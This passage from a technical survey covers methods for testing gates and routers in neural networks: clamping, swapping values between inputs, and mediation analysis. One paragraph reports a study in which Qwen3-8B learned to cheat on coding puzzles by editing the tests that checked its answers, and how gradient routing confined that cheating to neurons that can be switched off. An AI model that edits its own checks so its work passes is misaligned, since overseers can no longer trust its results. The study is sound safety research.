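The size of the forced weight makes all of these results harder to interpret. The added constant raised the target's weight to about 0.96, whereas a top-ranked expert normally has 0.42. Since Qwen's weights sum to one, the other seven experts were left with 0.04 between them instead of 0.58. The extra weight itself had a large effect. A constant of 6 already ranked the target first in every steered layer, but raising it to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

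They tested the religion expert at different weights and found an effect at 0.42 but none at 0.125, which helps separate the expert's effect from that of its weight. A random expert never raised religion words above their normal level at any weight. These results support their conclusion that the expert sets the direction of the effect and the weight sets its size. However, the router rescaled the weights, so the expert actually received 0.55 and 0.27. The test at a "natural" weight therefore used a somewhat higher weight than natural, and its result was not statistically significant on the second word list.

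A side effect of a clamp can also hide a real effect. OLMoE doesn't rescale its selected experts' weights to sum to one, so the same constant raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. The share of digits stayed at 0.04, but it rose to 0.28 when Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight at its original level. Researchers can check for such side effects by listing everything the clamp changes besides the intended value and repeating the test with those things held constant.

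All these comparisons change the gate and keep the prompt fixed, so they support the difference claim but do not test the sole-channel claim. They also show what a path can do when forced, which may differ from what routing does in ordinary use. When the researchers instead removed one expert that the model had selected itself, they found no reliable drop in the matching words.

### Gates built to be set by hand

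Some designers intend people to set the gate. An early example is in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method that controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. One experiment trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with two targets, a diamond and a ghost. The agent had two experts and a gating network that computed a number Γ between 0 and 1 from the state of the grid. The combined output was Γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) × (ghost expert).

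Training rewarded the agent for reaching either target. When a label showed which one it had reached, only that target's expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favor that expert. After training, setting Γ to 1 everywhere switched off the ghost expert, and the agent then headed for the diamond. With labels for 5% of targets, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

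With the gate clamped, the agent almost never sought out the ghost, but it still walked onto the ghost when it lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Cloud and colleagues also warn that an expert left alone has to act in situations that the other expert used to handle and that it was never trained for.

Later designs drop the learned gate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), each optional module has an on/off indicator that the operator sets, and a core module always runs. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two switchable sets of neurons, "retain" and "forget", to a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in code, where it could cheat by editing the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating, and the attempts it flagged updated only the forget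 neurons.

With both sets of neurons on, the trained model used the crude cheat in up to 38% of attempts. With the forget neurons off, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before this training. A comparison model had the same neurons and switch, but all its neurons learned from every attempt. With its forget neurons off, it still cheated in about 22% of attempts, because the rest of the network had learned to cheat too. Turning off the forget neurons removes the behavior only if training has kept it out of the rest of the network, and checking this requires testing the model with those neurons off.

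Before testing the model with the forget neurons off, Ward and colleagues also trained it that way on a separate set of coding problems. This avoids the problem that Cloud and colleagues warned about.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) directly measures what gets past a gate. Its network is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. It represents the scene as separate variables, including nuisance variables that the action cannot affect. A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies each message from one variable to another. The gated weights are not rescaled, so closing one gate blocks its message without strengthening the others, whereas closing a gate in Qwen's router would strengthen the rest.

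The leakage test compares two predictions of the next state from the same history, one made with the action and one without it. The action should not affect nuisance variables, so any difference in one of them is leakage. Both predictions use the same gate values because the gates depend on the scene, not on the action. The test therefore makes the comparison across a row of the table, where the gate is fixed and the input changes.

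In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block, the action's average predicted effect on nuisance variables was 0.0019 in an ordinary model. It fell to 0.00022 in a model where the action could enter only through the agent's own variable, and to 0.0000002 when that model also had trained gates. Training penalized open gates into variables that had not responded to the action, so the last figure reflects that penalty as well as the gates' design. Ordinary prediction error differed by at most 2% between the models, so it would not have revealed that the action was leaking into the nuisance variables.

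Prediction error was just as uninformative in an artificial system with known wiring, where a gate trained to send each action into a single variable selected a nuisance variable in every test case.

### Values the network never meets

A clamp can create an internal state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r. If a new state takes its first coordinate from one state in the disc and its second from another, it can lie as far as 1.41r from the center, outside the disc. The paper proves a similar result for almost every shape, and shows that three common kinds of intervention push real networks' states away from their natural distribution.

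The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Otherwise, the clamp may activate a hidden pathway like those Liu and Chen planted, or make the network prone to errors on other inputs. In one of their small example networks, a context value normally has to exceed 1 before the answer switches to a third class. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough, but this change doesn't show up on inputs with a low context value.

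A tester can first check the log to see whether the gate ever takes the clamped value without the clamp. A weight of 0.96 where 0.42 is normal is an obvious warning. The tester can then compare the internal states after the clamp with those from ordinary runs. In Grant and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, interventions that moved states further from their natural distribution also worked less well on new classes, and the distance explained 73% of the variation. The comparison should cover combinations of values as well as single ones, because Liu and Chen's test missed the pathways that only an unusual combination switched on. The tester should also repeat the clamp on very different kinds of prompt.

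For language models, a simple overall check is the probability the unmodified model assigns to text written under the clamp. In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own text averaged 0.8 nats of surprise per token. Text from the forced clock-time path averaged 8.6, which fell to 5.9 when Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight normal. Even then, the output was very unlike what the model normally writes.

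### Zero, average and resampled values

There is no single way to switch off a soft gate. Some testers set it to zero, some to its average, and some to its value on a randomly chosen input, which researchers call resampling. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. Let a be the value on the question at hand, a′ the value on a partner question of the opposite type, and m the midpoint between them. Clamping to v then has the dose

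λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a gate is at 0.8 on hard questions and 0.2 on easy ones, and 80% of questions are easy, so its average is 0.32. On a hard question, clamping the gate to its average gives a dose of −0.6. Clamping it to zero gives −1.67, well beyond the −1 that matches an easy question. Resampling gives −1 four times in five and +1, which leaves the gate unchanged, the rest of the time. Three testers using these three clamps could therefore correctly report different effects for the same gate.

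An average can also be an unnatural value. In another of Grant and colleagues' small networks, the two states that occur for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The network assigns class A to any positive score, and these states score 0.25 and 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero, so the network does not classify it as A.

The check is to clamp the gate at several values between its natural ones and plot the result. Ahmad and colleagues did this with neurons that carry a language model's verdict on whether a statement is true or false. They measured how much other components contributed to the verdict as they varied the dose to these neurons. Between −1 and +1 the contributions followed nearly straight lines, and lines fitted at three doses predicted responses at the doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the range. Beyond −1 the response leveled off. An effect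 that appears only outside the natural range is weak evidence about the gate's normal role.

Clamping a gate to zero can also lower accuracy by more than the lost information explains. When He and Wu switched off the channel in their small model, accuracy on questions that required it fell from about 98% to between 21% and 27%. But the module that gives the answer still had its own memory, and the best possible guesser with only the question and that memory would get 46% to 53%. Roughly 20 to 30 points of the drop therefore came from the model's poor handling of a switched-off channel. A tester who can work out this best possible score can compare it with the clamped score to separate this effect from the loss of information.

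### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can partly undo the effect of a clamp. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with values from other prompts. After some replacements, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the most likely answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost. Measuring only the final change would therefore have captured less than a third of the layer's direct contribution.

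Multiplying every measured effect by about three is unlikely to correct for this reliably, because the amount of repair differs between prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, on text from the full training distribution. They found that repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original loss. It had more than one mechanism, including a change in the final rescaling of the network's state and small sets of neurons that stopped opposing the removed signal.

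Ahmad and colleagues argue that most such cases follow a single rule, with no new component switching on. Some components act as counterweights, already opposing the main signal in ordinary runs. When a tester weakens the signal, their opposition weakens in proportion, which looks like repair. Of 81 later components examined in four models, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Their responses were linear, which favors this account over one in which a backup switches on at some threshold. But the evidence comes mainly from one true/false task, and the researchers chose components connected to words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights could be different elsewhere. If they are right, a gentler clamp will still cause compensation, though both the compensation and the effect will be smaller.

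None of these three studies clamped a router, but the same problem could affect the running example. With the gate closed, the figure for long deliberation on hard questions was 0.30. Some of that deliberation might come from later layers that respond to the missing signal and do little when the gate is open. This wouldn't matter to someone who wants an off switch, because the model still deliberates whatever the cause, but it would make the gate look less important in ordinary runs than it is.

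To check whether later components compensate for the clamp, the tester records their outputs in the unclamped run, then holds them at those values while clamping the gate. If clamping the gate now has a larger effect than it did when the later components could respond, they were compensating. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues compared a layer's direct contribution to the output with the total change after replacing it.

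### Redundant gates

If two gates can each do the job, clamping either one alone may change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads are mainly responsible for performing a name-completion task and eight others are known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact network barely identifies the backups, placing a backup above another head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grows after the three main heads are removed raises this to 94%.

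The same procedure works for gates. The tester clamps the gate with the largest effect, keeps it clamped, and measures the others again. Clamping whole groups of gates is a quicker check. Athmaram and colleagues found that steering only the few experts shared by a topic's Chinese and English words made the topic's words 2 to 4 times more probable, while steering the whole middle band of layers made them 17 to 28 times more probable. When they removed a single expert at a single layer, they found no effect, perhaps because they had changed too few experts.

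Redundancy can also make a gate look unused when it is in constant use. He and Wu gave two models a second route between their modules, and during training they set the main channel to zero on half the examples. Zeroing the channel in the trained models then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But inserting a message from a different input changed 76 and 134 answers to exactly those expected if the models were using that message. Random noise of matched size did so for 3 and 2 answers. Training had probably made the models rely on the other route when the channel was zero, but not when it carried a normal-looking message.

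In two models of another design, the channel really was idle. Zeroing what the modules received left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and inserting another input's messages changed none of them. Clamping the channel to zero therefore gave almost the same result whether the channel was in regular use or did nothing. Only substituting a realistic wrong value distinguished the two cases.

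## Swapping gate values between inputs

He and Wu could tell a busy channel from an idle one only by inserting a message from a different input. Counterfactual rerouting makes the same substitution in a gate. The tester runs the network on a donor input and records the gate's value, then runs the network on a receiver input with the recorded value in place of the gate's own. The tester then checks whether the result fits the gate's stated meaning. If the value means "hard question", inserting it when the network is given an easy question should make the network deliberate as long as it would on a hard one, and the answer should still be about the easy question.

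Swapping adds nothing to clamping when a gate has only two settings. In the running example, a donor can supply only "open" or "closed", and the table of clamped results already covers both. Swapping becomes useful when a gate has many settings. The routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B can select far more combinations of experts than a tester could try, and most never occur, but a donor supplies one that does. The tester can also choose donors by their properties, such as difficulty. Twenty hard questions will produce twenty different sets of router values, and if those values encode difficulty, all twenty sets should lengthen deliberation on an easy question.

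(Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, use the similar name "counterfactual routing" for something else. They try other sets of experts of the same size on a token and check whether any would have predicted it better. That measures how well the router chooses, and it involves no donor.)

### What a swap should produce

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a tester thinks that a location L holds the sum of the first two. The input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6. The tester replaces the contents of L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use L, the output stays at 6, and if L already holds the full sum, the output is 15.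 Clamping L to zero would show whether L affects the output, but a swap can also show what L holds.

The hypothesis here is a small program C with a variable S, which stands for the sum of the first two numbers. It passes if the network N and the program give the same output for every receiver x and donor x′:

N(x; L ← x′) = C(x; S ← x′).

The program is a causal abstraction of the network if each part of the program has a counterpart in the network that responds to interventions in the same way. Real networks rarely match the program on every pair of inputs, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also defines interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the program produce the same output.

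This score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In the running example, suppose the program is "deliberate at length exactly when the gate is open". When donor and receiver are both hard or both easy, the swap leaves the gate unchanged, and the program is right 95% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when a hard donor opens the gate for an easy question, but only 70% when an easy donor closes it for a hard one. With random pairs, the average is 87.5%, and the rival model whose gate does nothing would still score 50%.

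These scores fall to 80% and 5% if we count only the pairs for which the program predicts a change. Geiger and colleagues call such pairs "impactful" and counted a group of examples as a success only if it contained at least one. Reporting the two directions separately also helps, because the 70% comes from the bypass and isn't visible in the average.

They applied the method to BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples, ran every possible swap between them, and looked for the largest group of examples within which all swaps had the predicted effect. A probe could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

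A swap test covers only values that some input produces. *Causal Abstraction* defines a meaning only for those values. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the result as a separate, weaker relation, "interchange abstraction", which holds only for states the network itself produces. A perfect score therefore provides no evidence about the effect of a router weight of 0.96 if no input produces one.

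The same definition allows a quick check before any swap. If two inputs should have different labels but produce exactly the same gate value, the label fails.

Designers can also train a network to pass this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that rewards a network during training when swaps have the effect a chosen program predicts. To test a gate trained this way, the tester needs donor and receiver inputs that were not used in training.

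### Swapping the router and keeping the content

When a tester copies a donor's router scores into a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts and their weights change, but the experts still process the receiver's hidden state. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, separate these two parts exactly. Let g and h be the receiver's expert weights and hidden state, and g′ and h′ the donor's. The difference between the two runs in what the experts add to the layer is A + B, where

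A = Σ (g′ⱼ − gⱼ) fⱼ(h) and B = Σ g′ⱼ (fⱼ(h′) − fⱼ(h)).

A comes from changing the gate while keeping the content, and B from changing the content under the donor's gate.

Their donor was the same question as the receiver, preceded by a worked example, which changes which experts run. To test whether that change affects the output, they recorded the gate change (A) at every mixture-of-experts layer and added it to the run without the worked example, using 200 medical questions and three models. This changed the most likely next token at 3.1 to 4.0% of positions, 40 to 45% as many as the worked example itself changed. But random changes of the same size had 58 to 74% of A's effect. Adding the change in content (B) instead had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of random changes of equal size. Almost any disturbance of the same size would therefore have produced most of the gate change's effect, while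 the effect of the change in content was specific to it.

The effects of adding recorded values at all layers at once can build up differently than in an ordinary run, so these percentages are not exact shares of the worked example's effect. They still show that a swap's effect needs to be compared with both the full effect of the difference between donor and receiver and the effect of noise.

### RouteVerify: a shift toward the donor's label

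*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) shows that beating noise is still not enough. It tested whether routers carry a model's judgment about mistakes in mathematical reasoning, using 290 pairs of step-by-step solutions. The solutions in each pair address the same problem and share the same steps up to a certain point, where one continues correctly and the other makes its first error. The model reads the problem and the solution through that step, then judges the step as CORRECT or INCORRECT. Without intervention, the nine models tested were right on 57 to 79% of steps, where guessing would give 50%.

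The readout is the verification margin M, the average log-probability per token of the word INCORRECT minus that of CORRECT, so M is positive when INCORRECT has the higher average. Du and colleagues then swapped internal values between solutions at three places: the router scores, the combined output of the experts, and the residual state after the layer has added that output. The residual state also contains what attention and earlier layers have added.

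Their first measure, T, uses both swaps within a pair. Let C be the correct solution, E the erroneous one, and C←E the correct solution running with values from the erroneous one. Then

T = ½ {[M(C←E) − M(C)] − [M(E←C) − M(E)]}.

T is positive if, on average, each solution's margin moves toward the other's label. It looks like a direct test of whether the router carries correctness, but rearranging the formula shows a problem:

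2T = [M(E) − M(C)] − [M(E←C) − M(C←E)].

The first bracket is the gap between the two margins before the swap, and the second is the gap afterward. T is positive whenever the gap shrinks, even if it shrinks because of damage that only lowers the model's confidence.

The second measure, D, keeps the receiver r fixed and changes the donor. Both donors come from a different problem, one with an erroneous step and one with a correct step:

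D = M(r←erroneous donor) − M(r←correct donor).

Du and colleagues average D over the correct and the erroneous receiver in each pair. Damage that doesn't depend on whether the donor's step is correct affects both terms equally, so it cancels out.

The table illustrates the difference with invented margins. One swap halves every margin regardless of the donor, while the other changes a margin only when the donor's label differs from the receiver's.

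| Receiver | Margin before | Weakening swap, erroneous donor | Weakening swap, correct donor | Informative swap, erroneous donor | Informative swap, correct donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Erroneous step | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

For simplicity, we assume that a donor from the same pair has the same effect as one from another problem. Then T is ½ [(−1 + 2) − (1 − 2)] = 1 for both swaps. D is 0 for the weakening swap, because each receiver's margin is the same with either donor. For the informative swap, D is −1 − (−2) = 1 on the correct receiver and 2 − 1 = 1 on the erroneous one.

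### What the nine models did

A probe could predict whether a step was correct from the router scores of a single layer. In the eight models with recorded values, it ranked an erroneous step above a correct one 80 to 88% of the time (AUROC 0.80 to 0.88). A classifier given only the words of the step did so 74% of the time.

The next table gives the results of the swaps. "All routers" means that Du and colleagues replaced the scores of every router at every token of the step. The last column gives the results of a much smaller intervention, in which they replaced the residual state at one layer and one token.

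| Model | T, all routers | D, all routers (95% interval) | D, residual state at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.58 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1.21 | 0.22 (−0.01 to 0.45) | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.43 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.35 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.23 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.17 |
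| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.22 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.13 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.19 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.07) | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.14 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.07 |

T was positive in all nine models and larger than for random changes of the same size, though only barely larger in OLMoE. The routers therefore clearly affect the judgment. But D was reliably positive only in gpt-oss-20b. With nine models and 95% intervals, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 20% if the tests were independent, and Du and colleagues did not correct for this. At a single layer, router D was indistinguishable from zero in every model.

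The size of T also fits the weakening explanation. A swap that only weakens the model's judgment can close the gap between the two margins but not reverse it, so T can be at most half the original gap. The all-router swaps gave a T of 17 to 34% of the gap, which is within this limit. Swapping the residual state across the whole step gave 69 to 90% in four models, so it reversed their judgments.

Du and colleagues found that the single-layer swaps in the D runs changed the set of selected experts in 45 to 100% of cases, so a D near zero can't be explained by the swap hardly changing the routing. Correct and erroneous donors also disturbed the router scores by similar amounts.

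There is strong evidence against another possibility, that D is too crude to detect anything. D was positive on both kinds of receiver in eight of the nine models for the residual state, and in five for the experts' combined output. This evidence may not extend to the all-router swaps, because the residual swaps covered only one layer and one token. The intervals for router D are narrow in that setting but often much wider for the all-router swaps, about 0.47 in Gemma compared with 0.03 at a single layer.

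The upper ends of the intervals are therefore more informative than the count of one in nine. If paired and outside donors had the same effect, and donors with the receiver's own label changed nothing, D would equal T. In six models, the upper end of the interval for D is below 15% of T. In Gemma and OLMoE it is about 38% of T, which is too high to conclude that their routers carry little information about correctness.

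Gemma's result also depends on the scoring rule. Its tokenizer splits INCORRECT into three tokens and CORRECT into two. If answers are scored by total log-probability instead of the average per token, D becomes 0.55, and its interval, from 0.003 to 1.10, just excludes zero. Du and colleagues had chosen the per-token average as their main measure and kept to it.

They state other limits. They did not set a margin for equivalence in advance, so an interval that includes zero doesn't establish that the swap has no effect. Swapped values can push the network into states it doesn't normally reach. The readout is one judgment on a fixed text, so the results may not extend to reasoning the model writes itself. They did not identify individual experts. They left another 290 pairs untouched, and repeating the test on those would show whether the gpt-oss-20b result holds.

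### Choosing the donor

RouteVerify takes donors either from the same pair as the receiver or from outside it. The other solution in the pair shares the problem and all earlier steps, so little differs besides the step itself. Outside donors let the same receiver get both a correct and an erroneous value, but they differ from the receiver in more ways. They disturbed the router scores 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as paired donors. They also gave a larger T in eight models, which could easily be mistaken for stronger evidence. To limit the differences, Du and colleagues chose outside donors with the same type of error at a similar position in the solution.

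Donor and receiver texts usually differ in length, so the tester also needs a rule for which donor token supplies the value for each receiver token. RouteVerify stretches or compresses the donor's step to fit. If the receiver has R tokens and the donor has L, numbered from zero, receiver token j takes its value from donor token j(L − 1)/(R − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, a five-token receiver step would take values from tokens 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a nine-token donor step. The rule is simple, but the tokens it pairs may be unrelated.

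Even a well-chosen donor differs from the receiver in more than one way. An erroneous step may contain odd numbers or unusual wording, and its internal values may reflect those rather than the error. To estimate how much of D came from wording, Du and colleagues compared two donors with the same label, one of which scored as more error-like on a classifier given only the words. If wording doesn't matter, the two should have the same effect. Six of eight models passed this check. In OLMoE, the difference between same-label donors was about two-thirds of D for the residual state, so wording may account for much of that result.

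### Donors that make two meanings disagree

Where the task allows it, a better design makes the two candidate meanings predict opposite results. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) does this with prompts such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a number. The models tested (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B) have no built-in gate for this rule, so the candidate gate is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after a given layer. That state could hold the condition (whether the number is greater than 5) or the answer word. The condition normally determines the answer word, because every number above 5 gives "dog".

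Swapping the two words in the rule separates them. The receiver in the table has the standard rule and a number above 5, so its own answer is "dog".

| Donor | Condition in donor | Donor's answer | Result if the state holds the condition | Result if the state holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, small number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | true | cat | dog | cat |
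| Swapped rule, small number | false | dog | cat | dog |

The two donors with the swapped rule can show whether the state holds the condition or the answer word. The donor with the same rule and a small number can't, because it gives "cat" in both cases. In Gemma-3-4B, inserting the state from the swapped rule with a large number almost never changed the answer up to layer 22, while inserting the state from the swapped rule with a small number changed it in 97 to 100% of cases at layers 20 to 22. So the state there holds the condition. One layer later, the results reversed to 99% and 0%, so the state at that layer holds the answer word.

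Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in three models and six languages. They had decided beforehand that the small-number donor should change at least 60% of answers and the large-number donor at most 20%. The chosen layer met this criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the small-number donor changed 57%. They had chosen the layer using the standard-rule donor, which changes at least 95% of answers at several layers and so can't locate the condition precisely. At the layer where the condition is strongest, Qwen3-8B in Tamil also met the criterion.

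Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a separate router, a part of the state that assigns an answer word to the condition. At a later layer of each model, they trained a small set of directions so that swapping only the part of the state along them would exchange "dog" and "cat". The swap worked on all 32 new questions, but with the words "fox" and "owl", the same directions changed at most 1.3% of answers. They also tested the directions from Gemma-3-4B, but not those from the other two models, in Tamil and Chinese prompts, where the swap worked as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The directions are therefore tied to those two words and don't perform routing in general, which the perfect score alone would not have shown.

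Training on two pairs of words together also failed to produce a general router, at least in Gemma-3-4B. More complicated kinds of directions might still exist. When a tester has to fit part of a swap to data, some test pairs should differ from the training pairs in the respect that should be irrelevant if the label is correct.

For the gate in the running example, the equivalent of the swapped rule is a set of donors that separates difficulty from the features that usually accompany it, such as short hard questions and long easy ones. The test inserts each donor's gate value into the same receivers. The gate must have more than two settings, because two donors that both open a two-setting gate supply the same value.

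### When a swap succeeds, and when it fails

A successful swap shows that something in the donor's value changes behavior in the predicted direction, but that could be anything that always accompanies the intended difference. In the dog-and-cat prompts, the condition is false whenever the number is small, so a state that held "small number" would produce the same results as one that held "condition false". Thavarasa and Sukumar have evidence against this, because by layer 20, changing the state at the number's own position no longer affects the answer. They also describe a test that would settle the question, but they didn't run it. The donor has the number 4 and the rule "greater than 3", and the receiver has the number 2 and the rule "greater than 5". Since 4 satisfies the first rule but not the second, the answer becomes "dog" if the state holds the condition and stays "cat" if it holds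 the number.

A successful swap doesn't rule out a bypass either. The network in the running example has a bypass, but closing the gate with a value from an easy donor question still has the predicted effect on 70% of hard questions.

A failed swap has more possible explanations. The tester may have used the wrong token or layer. In Gemma-3-4B, swapping the state at the number's position changed 83% of answers at layer 14 and none by layer 20, because the information had moved to the last token. The experts may also be so similar that it hardly matters which ones run. In a model assembled from four closely related networks, Caruzzo and colleagues found that ordinary changes in the gate altered the layer's output by only about 1%. Later layers may also have compensated for the change.

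Real effects in opposite directions can also average to nearly zero. In a smaller experiment on natural errors, Du and colleagues replaced Gemma's router scores on erroneous solutions with its scores on correct ones. The margin changed by 0.001 on average, but the typical change, ignoring sign, was 0.111. The gate affected individual judgments, though not consistently in the direction of the donor's label.

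Finally, a gate value might have an effect only in combination with the content it was chosen for. Suppose a router sends erroneous steps to experts that detect errors. A swap that sends a correct receiver to those experts would change little, even though the router matters, because the receiver contains no error to detect. But sending an erroneous receiver to other experts should make the model miss the error, so D should be positive on erroneous receivers. In RouteVerify's all-router swaps, D was not reliably positive on them in any of the nine models.

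## Dividing an effect between the gate and the paths around it

Clamping and swapping can show that both a gate and a bypass affect behavior. Both do in the running example, so the next step is to work out how much each contributes to the 0.90 difference in long deliberation between hard and easy questions.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment works partly by causing something else. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect therefore combines a direct effect with a mediated one that runs through the aspirin. In a neural network, the input corresponds to the drug and the gate to the aspirin.

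### Total, direct and mediated effects

Let x₀ be the original kind of input (an easy question) and x₁ the new kind (a hard one). G(x) is the value the network itself gives the gate on input x, and Y(x, g) is the average behavior on input x with the gate set to g. Pearl defines four effects, with "indirect" as the term for "mediated":

| Effect | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x₁, G(x₁)) − Y(x₀, G(x₀)) | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
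| Controlled direct, gate fixed at g | Y(x₁, g) − Y(x₀, g) | 0.25 if closed, 0.05 if open |
| Natural direct | Y(x₁, G(x₀)) − Y(x₀, G(x₀)) | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Natural mediated | Y(x₀, G(x₁)) − Y(x₀, G(x₀)) | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |

The controlled direct effect is measured with the gate fixed at one value for every input, while the natural direct effect gives each input the gate value it would have had under the original condition. In the running example, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect with the gate closed, because the gate is closed on every easy question. If the gate instead opened on 20% of easy questions, and those questions otherwise behaved like the rest, the natural direct effect would be a weighted average of the two controlled direct effects, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21.

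The mediated effect has no controlled version, because fixing the gate at any value blocks only the path through it and leaves the paths around it open. To isolate the mediated effect, the tester has to keep the old input and set the gate to the value it would have had on the new input.

In medicine, this is nearly impossible, because researchers would have to give an untreated patient exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken after treatment, and they can't observe the same patient both ways. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomizing the treatment isn't enough to separate the two effects, and that randomizing the intermediate variable as well isn't enough if it interacts with the treatment. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct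 Effects*, explain that, without further assumptions, the natural direct effect doesn't correspond to any randomized experiment on the treatment, the intermediate variable and the outcome.

A network doesn't have this problem, because a tester can run the same input again under any intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues relied on this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which brought mediation analysis to language models. In one experiment, they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of GPT-2's shift from "she" toward "he" ran through particular neurons.

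They also studied attention heads, where the direct and mediated effects added up to roughly the total effect. They found this surprising in such a nonlinear model, and it does not always hold. In the running example, the natural direct and mediated effects add up to 0.25 + 0.85 = 1.10, more than the total effect of 0.90.

### Two ways to divide the same difference

The reason for the mismatch is easiest to see in a four-run design, which combines the old or new input with the old or new gate value. The running example's four cells come from the clamping experiment:

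| | Gate value from an easy question (closed) | Gate value from a hard question (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Hard question | 0.30 | 0.95 |

A tester can get from the ordinary result for easy questions (top left) to the one for hard questions (bottom right) in two ways. Changing the question first raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.30, and opening the gate then raises it to 0.95. This assigns 0.25 to the bypass and 0.65 to the gate. Opening the gate first raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.90, and changing the question then adds 0.05, which assigns 0.85 to the gate and 0.05 to the bypass. The gate's share of the total is therefore 72% or 94%, depending on the order.

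The gap of 0.20 is the size of the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened:

I = Y(x₁, G(x₁)) − Y(x₁, G(x₀)) − Y(x₀, G(x₁)) + Y(x₀, G(x₀)) = 0.95 − 0.30 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.20.

The negative sign means that the gate and the bypass partly substitute for each other. Either one can produce some of the same long deliberation, so that shared effect is attributed to whichever changes first. More data would make the measurements of the four cells more precise but would not determine how to divide the shared effect between the gate and the bypass.

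The interaction remains when the tester measures the same four cells in log-odds, which have no ceiling, so the 100% ceiling on rates isn't its only cause. In log-odds, the gate's share is 64% or 87%. The gap is about as wide as before, but both numbers change with the scale, so a report should also state the scale.

Interactions can be much stronger than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the natural direct and mediated effects are both zero even though the treatment works. A gate could behave the same way if the experts it chose lengthened deliberation only on questions that were in fact hard. The gate's share of the effect would then be 100% if the question changed first and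 0% if the gate changed first.

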